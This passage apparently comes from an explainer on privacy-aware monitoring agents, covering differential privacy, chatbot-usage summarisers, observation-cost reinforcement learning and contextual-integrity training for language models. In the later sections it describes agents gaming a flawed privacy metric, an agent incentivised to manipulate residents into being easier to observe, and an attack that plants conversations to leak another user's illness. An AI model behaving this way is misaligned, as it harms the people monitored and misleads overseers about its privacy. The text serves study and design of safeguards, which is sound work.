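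The town could set a *privacy budget*, a cap on the total privacy loss over the heat wave. To keep the ten-day total at 1, it could publish counts every day with $\varepsilon=0.1$, which adds more noise, or publish once with $\varepsilon=1$ and use the same counts for all ten days. Publishing once, with more accurate counts, is better if the hot districts stay the same, but daily counts may be better if the heat moves around.

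Differential privacy's guarantee covers only the difference that one person's record makes. If the counts show that a district has many cases, an insurer could raise premiums for everyone who lives there, including people who never visited a clinic. This doesn't violate differential privacy, because the insurer would have learned the same thing without any one resident's data.

### Hiding people from the agent that should help them

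With noisy counts, residents still have to trust the clinics, which know who their patients are. *Randomised response* removes the need for a trusted record-keeper by adding the noise before any data leaves the home. Each device reports its true flag with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite otherwise. When $\varepsilon=1$, the report is correct 73% of the time, and either report is at most $e$ times as likely from a flagged home as from an unflagged one. The method therefore meets the definition of differential privacy, applied to a change in one home's flag instead of the addition of a person.

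The true flag catches 70% of people in danger and 5% of everyone else. After randomisation, 59% of people in danger and 29% of the rest appear to be flagged. In the hot districts, the town sees 602 flags, of which about 36 are for people in danger. Its 500 visits find 29.5 people, compared with 45.5 if the flags are exact. Without clinic counts to narrow the search, randomisation reduces the number of people found much more. The whole town produces about 2,950 flags, and 500 visits to those homes find about 10 people, compared with about 62 if the flags are exact.

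The randomised flags are also poor for counting. The town could estimate how many homes in each district have a true flag by correcting for the known error rate. But with 1,000 residents per district, the estimate has a standard error of about 30, and the real difference between a hot and a cold district is only 16 flags. The Laplace mechanism needs noise of only 1.4 because somebody trustworthy adds up the exact numbers first.

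Using the weighing method, the town would probably reject randomised flags. With harm set at the town's figure of 0.003 per resident, exact readings in the hot districts scored 39.5, while randomised flags would score at most 29.5 even if they did no harm. Randomised flags are the better choice only if they reduce harm by more than 0.008 per resident.

No cleverer method can avoid this loss. Suppose a published list says whether each resident needs a visit, and has a probability $\gamma$ of being right about her whichever is true. If she is in danger, the list marks her with probability $\gamma$. If she isn't, it marks her with probability $1-\gamma$. Differential privacy requires the first to be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the second, so

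$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the list can be right about each person at most 73% of the time, a limit that randomised response reaches. To be right 99% of the time, it needs an $\varepsilon$ of at least 4.6. Kohli and Blumenstock prove a more general version of this result. With a small $\varepsilon$, an agent can't reliably send a nurse to a particular woman in danger, because it can't tell whether she is in danger.

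Jacobsen and Kohli therefore use a weaker guarantee called *joint differential privacy*. It lets the decision about a person depend fully on her own data, but changing her data must hardly affect what everyone else receives. So the other residents can't learn much about her even if they pool everything they receive. One way to achieve this is to publish a noisy rule and let each person's device apply it. For example, the town could use noisy statistics to choose a risk score above which a home should get a visit, then publish that number. Each device would ask for a visit if its own score is higher.

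In the models Jacobsen and Kohli study, the benefit lost to the noise added for privacy becomes negligible as the population grows. They also find that the privacy parameter has little effect on whether it is better to target individuals or groups. These results apply less well to small towns, where the noise is larger relative to the numbers.

Joint differential privacy also can't hide the visit itself. The nurse has to know the address, and the neighbours can see her at the door. When the agent has exact flags for the hot districts, 45.5 of its 500 visits reach someone in danger, so a neighbour who sees the nurse arrive should raise his estimate that the resident is in danger from 3% to about 9%. If she visited only flagged homes, his estimate should rise to 30%. The random visits that help the town check its flags therefore also give flagged residents some privacy.

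### What noise costs in aid programmes

Results from real phone records fit this distinction between groups and individuals. Kohli and colleagues added Laplace noise to counts of trips between regions and simulated how officials would use them. One simulated use was finding the three areas that received the most people after a battle in Afghanistan or an earthquake in Rwanda. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, 90–100% of the areas chosen from the noisy counts matched those chosen from the exact counts.

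They also simulated a pandemic in Afghanistan, in which officials impose restrictions on an area when a model estimates that 20% of people there have the disease. Noisy counts led to the same decision as exact counts 96–99% of the time for provinces, but only 72–91% for the smaller districts. Fewer people travel between districts, so the same amount of noise distorts their counts more.

In these simulations, $\varepsilon$ was the privacy loss for a single trip. The pandemic simulation used 305 days of data, in which the average person made 14 trips between provinces, for a total privacy loss of 7. For trips between districts, the total was 26. The researchers describe a loss of 7 as letting an adversary learn at most seven times as much. But by the definition above, it lets the odds change by a factor of up to $e^7$, or about 1,100. The researchers also report that Google's public reports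 on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic had a privacy loss of 2.64 a day, which would add up to 805 over 305 days.

Totals that large guarantee almost no privacy, though the actual risk may be much smaller than that suggests. Kohli and colleagues tested a method for guessing whose data the exact counts included, and it did only slightly better than chance. Adding noise to the counts reduced its success by 3% at most. But a stronger attack might do better, and a formal guarantee is meant to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

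Noise does more harm when a programme has to choose individuals. The cash programme in Togo used phone data to look for the poorest 29% of people. Kohli and Blumenstock simulated what would have happened if the phone companies had first made each subscriber's data differentially private, with a total $\varepsilon$ of between 2.5 and 4. Nationally, about 115,000 more poor people would have wrongly missed out, roughly 8% of all the adults the programme was meant to reach.

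To reduce this loss, they propose *targeted differential privacy*, which hides only small differences between people. They scale the data so that any two people differ by at most 2, then require the privacy guarantee only for pairs who differ by at most a smaller number $B$. The programme can still distinguish a very poor subscriber from a comfortable one, but has trouble distinguishing two similar subscribers. With $B=0.25$, only about 2,000 additional poor people would have missed out.

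Kohli and Blumenstock conclude that privacy can often be improved a lot with little loss of accuracy, but this depends on the attack. On their scale from 0 to 1, targeted privacy was only 12.6% worse than standard differential privacy at preventing an attacker from singling out somebody's record. But against an attacker trying to distinguish likely from unlikely values of a person's data, it scored 0.07, compared with 0.84 for the standard kind. This weakness is hard to avoid because the programme needs to distinguish poor people from those who are better off.

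With very small values of $B$, the noise slightly improved the targeting, probably by stopping the model from fitting quirks in its training data. Blackwell's theorem rules out such an improvement for an ideal decision maker, but not for a model trained on about 4,200 survey responses.

### Summarising conversations with chatbots

AI companies face a similar choice when they study how people use their chatbots. Text is harder to protect than counts, because a one-sentence summary can contain almost any private detail.

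*Clio* (2024), a paper by Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues, describes an early system that Anthropic built for this. The company's chatbot, Claude, reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The system groups similar answers into clusters, drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and has Claude describe the rest without identifying details. Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that its employees don't get access to raw conversations through this system.

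The system is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them.

None of these safeguards has a mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that personal information could get through several stages if they all fail in the same way, and that a summary might expose a community without identifying any of its members. The evidence that the system works comes from testing. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project.

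That is good evidence about one release and one kind of attacker. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used a local copy of the system and synthetic medical chats to show that an outsider who plants conversations can sometimes make the summaries reveal another user's illness. Anthropic considers this attack possible but too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because the outsider wouldn't know in advance when the company will sample conversations or what it will ask about them.

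Google researchers took a more formal approach in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). *SHIP* (2026), which compares five methods with formal guarantees, describes their system as a differentially private version of Clio.

1. A differentially private algorithm chooses the centres of the clusters, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
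3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords in each cluster and adds noise to the counts.
4. A language model writes a summary of each cluster from its most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversations.

The last step adds no privacy loss, because processing a differentially private result can't weaken its guarantee. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a language model reliably leaving out names. The privacy losses from the first three steps add up by basic composition. The clustering also introduces a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails.

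Strengthening this protection makes the summaries cover fewer topics. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in their own summaries. With a total $\varepsilon$ of 16 for these steps, the score was 0.72. With a stricter total of 4, it was 0.08, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to about 300. An $\varepsilon$ of 16 lets the odds change by a factor of nearly 9 million, so the version that covers more topics has a very weak formal guarantee. The researchers couldn't tell which topics disappeared. If they were mainly the rare ones, the system would be least useful for noticing unusual kinds of distress.

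The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so someone who has discussed her illness in 20 conversations could have 20 times the privacy loss. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a whole user as an open problem. Google still holds the original chats, so users have to trust it with them.

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one conversation, but a private detail that appears in many conversations could still appear in the summaries. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a later Google study that uses the system, therefore goes too far when it claims that its summaries won't contain sensitive data even if the keywords do.

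A company could use either system to notice that more people are talking about suicide, but not to find out which of them need help. To find them, it needs something like the detector in the earlier illustration, where about 12% of alarms were true. If the company protected users' privacy by applying randomised response with $\varepsilon=1$ to the detector's output, it would get about 274,000 alarms for every million users, and fewer than 0.4% of them would be true.

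## Training an agent to observe sparingly

The invented town may not know in advance which days or districts will need meter readings, which makes it hard to write fixed rules for when to take them. It could instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. The *state* is the true situation, such as which residents are in danger today. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as sending a nurse to an address. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here one point for each person in danger whom the agent finds. An *observation* is what the agent sees of the state. The aim of training is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent knows, that earns the highest expected total reward.

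In games, the agent can often see the whole state at every step without penalty. An agent trained this way has no reason to learn restraint, since extra data with no penalty never lower an ideal agent's expected reward. Designers can change this by making observation an action that carries a penalty.

### Paying to look

Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, split each decision in two. The agent chooses a control action, which affects the world, and also chooses whether to observe ($m=1$) or not ($m=0$). If it observes, it pays a cost $c$ and sees the state exactly. Otherwise it sees nothing and has to rely on its *belief*, a probability for each possible state based on what it saw and did earlier. It tries to maximise

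$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t - c\,m_t)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, give a rule for deciding when to pay. Let $b(s)$ be the agent's belief about the next state and $Q(s,a)$ the total future reward it expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Without looking, it must take the action $a_b$ that is best on average over its belief. If it looks, it can take the best action for the actual state. The *measuring value* is the expected improvement minus the cost:

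$$\text{MV}=\gamma\sum_s b(s)\Big[\max_a Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_b)\Big]-c.$$

The agent should look if this is at least zero. Suppose the next state is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and each state has one right action, worth 1 point. An agent that doesn't look can expect 0.8 points by acting as if the state is A. One that looks gets $1-c$, so (with $\gamma=1$) looking is worthwhile if $c$ is at most 0.2. As before, this compares $V_1-V_0$ with the cost, but $Q$ also includes later consequences.

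Whether a trained agent can stop observing depends on what is hidden from it, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*. If the agent is uncertain only about how good each action is, it can stop once it has learned this. If the hidden state keeps changing by chance, it may have to keep observing even when it has a perfect model of how the world works. Residents' health changes from day to day, so the town's agent would always need some fresh data.

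Gao and colleagues also replace the fixed penalty for observing with a more realistic one. Their example is an app that encourages physical activity and can survey users about how committed they are to being active. Surveys are a burden, and too many may make users disengage. In the model, a survey therefore changes the user's future state, which lowers the agent's future rewards. Designers don't have to guess how large the penalty should be, but the method only counts harm that eventually reduces the reward.

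### Penalties, budgets and prohibitions

Nam and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward. The town's earlier score, $F-pN$, does the same, with a penalty of $p$ for each resident whose meter the agent reads. But a penalty doesn't limit the total number of readings. When $p$ is 0.002, the agent takes 10,000 readings on every dangerous day, however many such days there are.

A *constrained decision process* sets a limit and lets the price adjust. The agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected cost below a cap. Let $n_t$ be the number of meters it reads on day $t$ and $B$ its privacy budget, which here is a cap on readings over the whole heat wave. The problem is

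$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t n_t\Big]\le B.$$

To solve it, a designer can introduce a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda\ge 0$, which acts as a price for each reading:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t n_t\Big]-B\Big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is the penalty problem again. The difference is that training changes $\lambda$ until the agent keeps to its budget:

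1. Choose $B$, set $\lambda$ to 0 and start with any policy.
2. Run the policy through many simulated heat waves, recording how many people it finds and the average number of readings, $\bar N$.
3. Adjust the policy to increase the number of people found minus $\lambda$ times the number of readings. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until it stops improving.
4. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\bar N-B))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The price rises if the agent went over budget and falls if it stayed under.
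5. Go back to step 2 until the price settles.
6. Freeze the policy and run it on new simulated heat waves. Reject it if it goes over budget.

Suppose the invented heat wave lasts ten days, and the weather forecast identifies the only two on which residents are in danger. The budget is 20,000 readings, and each day the agent can read no meters, only those in the hot districts, or all of them. At a price of zero, it loses nothing by reading every meter every day, so it may take 100,000 readings, 80,000 over budget. With $\eta=10^{-8}$, the price then rises to 0.0008. At that price, the agent stops reading meters on the eight quiet days, when readings help nobody. It still reads every meter on the two dangerous days, because reading the cooler districts is worthwhile until the price reaches 0.0025. This uses exactly 20,000 readings, so the price stops changing.

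With a budget of 10,000 readings, training doesn't settle on one policy. When the penalty on readings rises past 0.0025, the agent drops from 20,000 readings to 4,000. That is under budget, so the penalty falls and the agent goes back to 20,000. Using the 20,000-reading policy in three-eighths of heat waves and the 4,000-reading policy in the rest would meet the budget on average. But a town that just keeps the last policy from training may get one that takes twice as many readings as it allowed, which step 6 is meant to catch.

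A budget that applies only on average may also be a weaker limit than residents expect. If half of all heat waves had four dangerous days and the other half had none, the agent could take 40,000 readings in each dangerous heat wave and none in the others, and still average 20,000. To enforce the limit in every heat wave, the designer can make the remaining budget part of the state and block further readings when it reaches zero.

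A fixed prohibition removes an action altogether. The agent then chooses only among policies in an allowed set $\Pi_0$, none of which ever takes the forbidden action:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_0}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

Software outside the agent can enforce a prohibition by refusing the request. In the invented town, microphones in all 10,000 homes find about 14 more people, or 0.0014 per home. With a penalty of 0.003 per home, the agent leaves them off. But if an official triples the reward for finding someone because deaths are rising, the microphones become worth 0.0042 per home and the agent turns them on. Under a prohibition, they stay off whatever the reward. But a prohibition covers only what somebody thought to forbid, and it can't make an exception even when nearly everyone would want one.

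The town could reasonably combine all three by prohibiting microphones, setting a budget for meter readings, and penalizing the agent slightly for each reading within the budget. Without that penalty, the agent has no reason to leave spare readings unused.

### An average limit or a daily limit

A budget of 20,000 readings over ten days averages 2,000 a day. The town could instead limit the agent to 2,000 readings on any one day. Both rules allow the same total, but they lead to very different monitoring.

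| Rule (invented figures) | Meters read on each dangerous day | People found on each dangerous day | Most readings allowed in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2,000 a day | 10,000 | 65.7 | 20,000 |
| No more than 2,000 on any day | 2,000 | 45.5 | 20,000 |

The average limit lets the agent save its readings for the days when they matter. Under the daily limit, it can never cover everyone at once. Reading different districts on different days doesn't solve this, because a reading from a mild day doesn't show who is in danger on a hot one.

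The daily limit is easier to check, because an inspector can count the readings every evening. It also reduces the harm from a wrong forecast. Suppose an agent with an average limit reads all 10,000 meters on a day that turns out to be mild. If it then uses its other 10,000 readings on the first dangerous day, it must rely on clinic counts alone on the second. It finds $65.7+15=80.7$ people over the two dangerous days, compared with 91 under the daily limit. A more cautious agent would save some readings, but it would have to learn to do this from simulations that include wrong forecasts.

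The limits also spread the loss of privacy differently. With the average limit, the agent reads each resident's meter on two days. With the daily limit, it could read the same 2,000 people's meters on all ten days and no one else's. For heat, which meteorologists can forecast fairly well, the average limit seems better, provided the town also caps how many days the agent may read any one person's meter. For dangers that arrive without warning, the case for the daily limit is stronger.

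### Results in simulations

Nam and colleagues tested their approach on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient had one of 720 combinations of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each of up to five steps, the agent chose whether to give each of three treatments (antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, and ventilation) and whether to give up some of its score to see the patient's condition. The agent earned 1 point if the patient was discharged and 0 if the patient died.

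The agent that chose when to look scored an average of 0.754 after a penalty of 0.1 per observation, compared with 0.492 for one that always looked. It was the only method tested that beat a policy of keeping the patient neither dead nor discharged, which would score 0.693. But halving the penalty raised the always-looking agent's score by 0.146, which suggests that the full penalty reduced it by about 0.29, slightly more than the 0.26 gap between the two agents. The selective agent probably scored higher because it was penalized for fewer observations, not because it treated patients better.

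Nam and colleagues also proved that their method eventually finds a nearly optimal policy. However, the number of training patients the proof requires grows with the fifth power of the number of states. For 720 states, that factor alone is about 190 trillion. Their experiment used 1,000 patients for this stage of training, so the proof doesn't cover its result.

Krale and colleagues used a simpler test of whether agents look when they should. The agent takes a gamble that wins 80% of the time. It can check whether it is about to lose and, if so, start again, but each check carries a penalty that reduces its reward. Looking is worthwhile if the penalty is up to 0.16. At a penalty of 0.10, the ideal policy earns 0.875 and an agent that never looks earns 0.8. Their best agent earned 0.86. An adapted version of Nam's method stopped looking altogether and earned 0.81. Every method they tested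 stopped looking in some cases where the penalty was still low enough to make looking worthwhile.

One earlier method takes no measurements once training has finished. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, reported that their agent naturally shifted from costly measurements to its own estimates as it trained. According to Krale and colleagues, this happens whether or not measurements are useful. The method estimates the value of acting with and without a measurement. It updates both estimates using the same reward and next state but subtracts the measurement cost from only the first, so measuring always ends up with the lower estimated value. If a town's agent stopped taking readings, the town might mistake this error in the learning rule for restraint. To tell the difference, the town could sometimes force a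 reading and check whether it would have changed the agent's decision.

Looking can improve an agent's performance a lot. On a four-by-four grid with holes to avoid, where a move sometimes carries the agent two squares instead of one, Krale and colleagues' two agents scored 0.75 and 0.65, while methods that never looked scored about 0.4. But performance fell quickly on larger grids, and a town has far more possible states than any of these grids.

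In these experiments the agent sees either everything or nothing. *To Measure or Not* (2025) instead studies crop management, where an agent can pay for some measurements and skip others, which is closer to the town's choice among clinic counts, meters and microphones.

Neither Nam's experiments nor Krale's trained an agent on a real population. Simulated patients don't avoid the clinic for fear of being monitored, so the results show that agents can learn to weigh a specified penalty for observing, but not that the penalty is the right size.

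### Actions that reveal a secret

An agent that observes sparingly can still reveal what it knows through its actions, as when a neighbour sees a nurse arrive. Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, train agents to limit this kind of leak. They measure it as the *mutual information* between the action $a$ and a sensitive fact $u$:

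$$I(a;u)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(u\mid a)-\log P(u)\big].$$

This is the average amount that an observer who knows the policy learns about the fact from seeing the action. It is zero if the action is equally likely whatever the fact is. Cundy and Ermon limit this quantity at each step and enforce the limit with Lagrange multipliers. In their experiments, though, they chose the multipliers by trying a few values, so in practice the multipliers are fixed penalties.

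The paper's clearest example is a virtual assistant that connects its owner to websites through one of four servers. The secret is the owner's internet address, which determines which server is fastest. Without a limit, the assistant always picks the fastest server and reveals the address completely ($I=1.38$, where the maximum is $\log 4\approx1.39$). With the limit, it uses the first of its ten steps to buy a private network connection, which makes all four servers almost equally good, and then always uses the same one. The leak falls to about 0.005, and the total reward falls from 10 to 8.1. The example shows that an agent can sometimes protect a secret by changing the situation so that it no longer needs to use the secret. A differentially private method from earlier work, which adds noise to the agent's estimates of how good each action is, leaked more (0.11) and got less reward (7.5),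 but it aims at a different guarantee, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

Cundy and Ermon also simulated food aid, using census records of 5,304 people in Washington, D.C. The agent decided whom to help, and its decisions had to reveal nothing about race. It met this requirement with little change to the final distribution of incomes, but it had to make some decisions at random. Without the requirement, the agent gave aid strictly to people below the poverty line. If poverty is more common in one group, an agent whose decisions reveal nothing about race must still help the same share of both groups, so some poor people in the worse-off group may miss out. A town that required its visits to reveal nothing about age could have the same problem, since the oldest residents are probably in the most danger.

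The limit also covers only what an observer learns from a single action, so a neighbour who watches the nurse's visits for ten days may learn much more. The limit doesn't reduce what the agent knows either, because the agent can see the sensitive fact throughout.

### Privacy for the people an agent learned from

A trained policy can also reveal information about the people whose data shaped it. Vietri, Balle and colleagues (2020), in *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees*, address this with joint differential privacy, which limits what one person's data can reveal to everyone else. Each person interacts with the agent in turn. Let $M_{-t}(U)$ be everything the agent outputs to people other than person $t$, including the final policy, when the sequence of people is $U$. If $U'$ differs from $U$ only in person $t$, then for every set $E$ of possible outputs

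$$\Pr[M_{-t}(U)\in E]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{-t}(U')\in E].$$

Their algorithm keeps counts of how often the agent has taken each action in each state, what reward followed and which state came next. It adds noise to these counts and plans using only the noisy versions. If an agent reported a running total after each person and added the same random number every time, the people just before and just after person $t$ could subtract one total from the other. The random number would cancel out, and after allowing for their own data, they would know person $t$'s data exactly.

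Vietri and colleagues bound the *regret*, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per person and $T$ people, it is at most about

$$H^2\sqrt{SAT}+\frac{SAH^3+S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first part is the ordinary cost of learning and the second is the cost of privacy. The cost of privacy hardly grows with the number of people, so for a large enough population it becomes negligible. *On The Sample Complexity Of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* finds that the cost is often similarly minor for several widely used methods that adjust the policy directly.

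"Large enough" may mean very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the privacy part of the bound is 220,000 points. The agent can lose at most 10 points per person, or 100,000 over 10,000 people, so the bound is uninformative for a population the size of the invented town's. The actual loss from privacy could be much lower, because the minimum that Vietri and colleagues prove is only about $SAH/\varepsilon$, which is 200 here. The privacy guarantee also weakens for someone who comes back repeatedly, as residents would during a heat wave.

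This kind of privacy protects a resident from other residents and from anyone who obtains the trained policy, but not from the town, because the agent still receives her true data. A town could advertise its agent as "differentially private" on this basis and still read every meter every day.

### How learned restraint fails

The agent may infer a forbidden fact from permitted data. Cundy and Ermon note that removing a sensitive variable from the agent's input fails to hide it if other variables are correlated with it, as postcode is with race. An agent that assigns shifts without seeing medical records may still reveal who is ill, because illness affects availability and performance. A designer can detect such leaks by training a separate model to guess the forbidden fact from the agent's actions. If the model guesses better than it could from the fact's overall frequency alone, the actions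 are leaking the fact.

The agent may also exploit a poor measure of privacy. In another of Cundy and Ermon's experiments, an agent was trained to keep a drifting particle near the centre of a plane while hiding its position along one axis. The leakage measure used in training was calculated as if positions followed a bell curve. The agent reduced the leak to zero by this measure, but a second measure, calculated without that assumption, showed the leak growing at later steps as the positions departed from a bell curve. The warning sign is a perfect score on the training measure alongside a worsening score on a measure the agent never trained against.

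A budget for meter readings has a similar weakness, because it ignores how long the agent keeps them. One way to account for this is to measure *exposure*, the number of people observed times the number of data types times the number of days the data is kept. Two thousand readings kept for one day give an exposure of 2,000. If the agent keeps the same readings for 30 days, the exposure is 60,000.

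Agents may collect far too much data while they are learning. In the sepsis experiment, Nam and colleagues' agent observed each of the first 1,000 patients at every step. They acknowledge that their guarantee ignores the potentially significant cost of this stage, and that extensive exploration may be unethical in some settings. In the invented town, reading everyone's meter for ten days would take 100,000 readings, five times the budget, before the agent had learned to save any. The town could train the agent on simulations or existing records instead, although residents may not have agreed to that use of their records either. If the agent must learn on real people, those readings should count towards the budget, and designers should report them alongside the finished agent's, because the agent probably observes the most during training.

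Finally, the agent may steer people into being easier to observe. An example from Krale and colleagues shows how the incentive arises. An agent can choose between two paths. One has a very slightly higher reward, but the agent must then observe the state at every step and take a penalty each time. On the other, it always knows the state without observing. Their own method takes the first path because it ignores future uncertainty when it chooses how to act. A better planner would take the second path and avoid the penalties. This is harmless on a grid, but an agent that monitors people could have the same incentive to make them more predictable.

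Suppose the town's agent loses 0.0025 points each time it reads a meter, and it expects to read one resident's meter on eight more days. If a nurse visits her and persuades her to phone in every morning instead, the agent saves 0.02 points. A visit to an unflagged home in a hot district has about a 1% chance of finding someone in danger, so it is worth about 0.01 points. If persuasion works more than half the time, the agent scores higher by sending nurses to persuade healthy residents to phone in than by sending them to look for people in danger. This is a prediction from the mathematics, since none of the experiments by Nam, Krale or Cundy and their colleagues tested for it with real people. The town could watch for it by checking whether visits are shifting towards residents who are easy to persuade, and whether phone calls are increasing while the number of people found in danger is not.

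## Teaching language-model agents which information may flow where

A budget for meter readings limits how much an agent observes, but not what it tells people afterwards. This matters most for agents built on language models, which read free text such as case notes and emails and write messages. Suppose the agent in the invented town has a file on a resident that records her address, that she gets confused in the heat, and that she has a lodger. The nurse who visits her needs the address and should know about the confusion, but doesn't need to know about the lodger. If the agent asks the electricity company to check a faulty meter, the company needs only the address.

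### Why a list of secrets fails

The simplest safeguard is a list of facts that the agent must never pass on, but it applies the same rule to every recipient. Listing the fact that a resident is confused would stop the agent from telling the nurse, while leaving it off could let the agent tell the electricity company.

Information that is appropriate to share in one situation is often inappropriate to share in another. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) automatically labelled 26 kinds of personal information, from phone numbers to medication, as appropriate or inappropriate to share in each of eight situations. Only 8 of the 26 labels were the same for booking a doctor's appointment and asking for film recommendations. A designer could write a separate list for each situation, but would have to extend the lists for every new recipient and type of data. The lists would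 still be hard to apply to facts buried in emails or photographs.

A list also misses what the recipient can infer. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting agenda that mentioned "procedure deviations" and "remediation actions" but not the confidential audit behind the meeting. The manager under review could infer the audit from the agenda. The agent therefore has to judge each message by who will receive it, what they already know and why they need it, the kinds of facts that matter in contextual integrity.

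### Rewarding appropriate messages

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to make this judgement using only about 700 examples, all written by GPT-4. In a typical example, a user wants to book a restaurant for a private event. GPT-4 classed the user's name, the date and the number of guests as details the restaurant needs, and financial details and medical history as details it should not receive. It then mixed all the details together without marking which were which.

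Training works as follows:

1. The model reads the request and the details, reasons in writing about what to share, and then writes its message.
2. A program searches the message for keywords. If $A$ is the set of required keywords and $D$ the set of restricted ones, the reward is

$$R=\frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|}-\frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}.$$

3. The model writes several messages for the same request. Each message gets a score of $(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{sd}$, where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group.
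4. Training makes messages with positive scores more likely and messages with negative scores less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

With one keyword per detail, a restaurant message that includes all three required details and one of the two restricted ones scores $1-\tfrac12=0.5$. A message that includes everything or nothing scores 0, so the model can't do well by always sharing or always refusing. If the model fails to separate its reasoning from its message in the required format, it scores −1.

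Training raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's test messages with no restricted details from 47% to 75%. The share that also included every required detail rose from 30% to 48%. Lan and colleagues then tried the model on PrivacyLens, a separate test in which assistants use software tools to complete tasks. Among its helpful responses, the share that leaked something fell from 52% to 34%. That drop is good evidence that the model learned more than the style of GPT-4's examples.

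The keyword search is a weak point. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *PrivacyAlign* that 5% of the training examples reward and penalise the same text. In one hotel booking, "250 attendees" is both required and restricted. The search also misses paraphrases. If "depression" is a restricted keyword, the model can write that someone has felt hopeless for months without losing any reward.

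### Learning from people's judgements

GPT-4 also decided what counted as private in those examples, whereas Tamber and colleagues asked people. They used language models to invent 1,350 situations in which an assistant reads emails, calendars or other records and then sends a message. They kept only the situations in which an assistant had leaked something, and chose two competing messages for each.

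The researchers then recruited 599 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read the story, the user's instruction and both messages, and marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed. They also chose the better message and explained their choice in writing. Participants saw an AI-generated comparison of the details in each message only after answering, and could use it to correct oversights. The researchers collected at least two sets of answers for each training situation and three for each test situation.

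They turned these answers into a reward in two ways. First, they trained a model to predict people's preferences and whether people would call a message a leak. Second, they had a language model judge new messages while showing it people's answers for the same situation. The agent writes four messages, and the judge compares every pair in both orders, on a scale from −2 to 2. Each message's reward is its average margin over the other three. Because an agent could avoid most leaks by writing almost nothing, a message loses up to 4 points if it is less than half the average length of the two original messages.

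They compared both methods with Lan's keyword reward. The results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, one of three small models they trained, were as follows.

| Training | Messages that leak | Messages that omit something needed | Messages that do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 53% | 19% |
| Keyword reward | 38% | 62% | 22% |
| Model trained to predict people's answers | 28% | 62% | 26% |
| Judge that sees people's answers | 29% | 51% | 33% |

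The keyword reward and the trained reward model reduced leaks partly by making the agent withhold more information. Only the judge given people's answers reduced leaks without increasing omissions. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because their training situations came from the same process as the test, whereas the keyword method used Lan's examples. On PrivacyLens, training with the judge cut this model's leak rate from 49% to 38%, but that of another small model, Qwen3-4B, only from 54% to 52%.

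Even after the best training, two-thirds of the small model's messages leaked or omitted something. GPT-5.5, a much larger model, got 63% of messages right without this training. The largest model either team trained had 14 billion parameters, so neither study shows how much a leading model would gain from such training.

### Telling the agent to be careful

Telling an agent to protect privacy takes much less work than training it, but the effect varies widely. In Tamber's test, a prompt that stressed privacy reduced GPT-5.5's leaks from 23% of messages to 15% but made no real difference to Qwen3-4B, which leaked in 63% of cases either way. Staab and colleagues gave three models a privacy instruction for a series of tasks. The share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

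One probable reason is that an instruction to "preserve privacy" doesn't specify which facts to withhold from which recipients. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed less of its work but its leak rate hardly changed, so it had become more cautious in general without getting better at recognising leaks.

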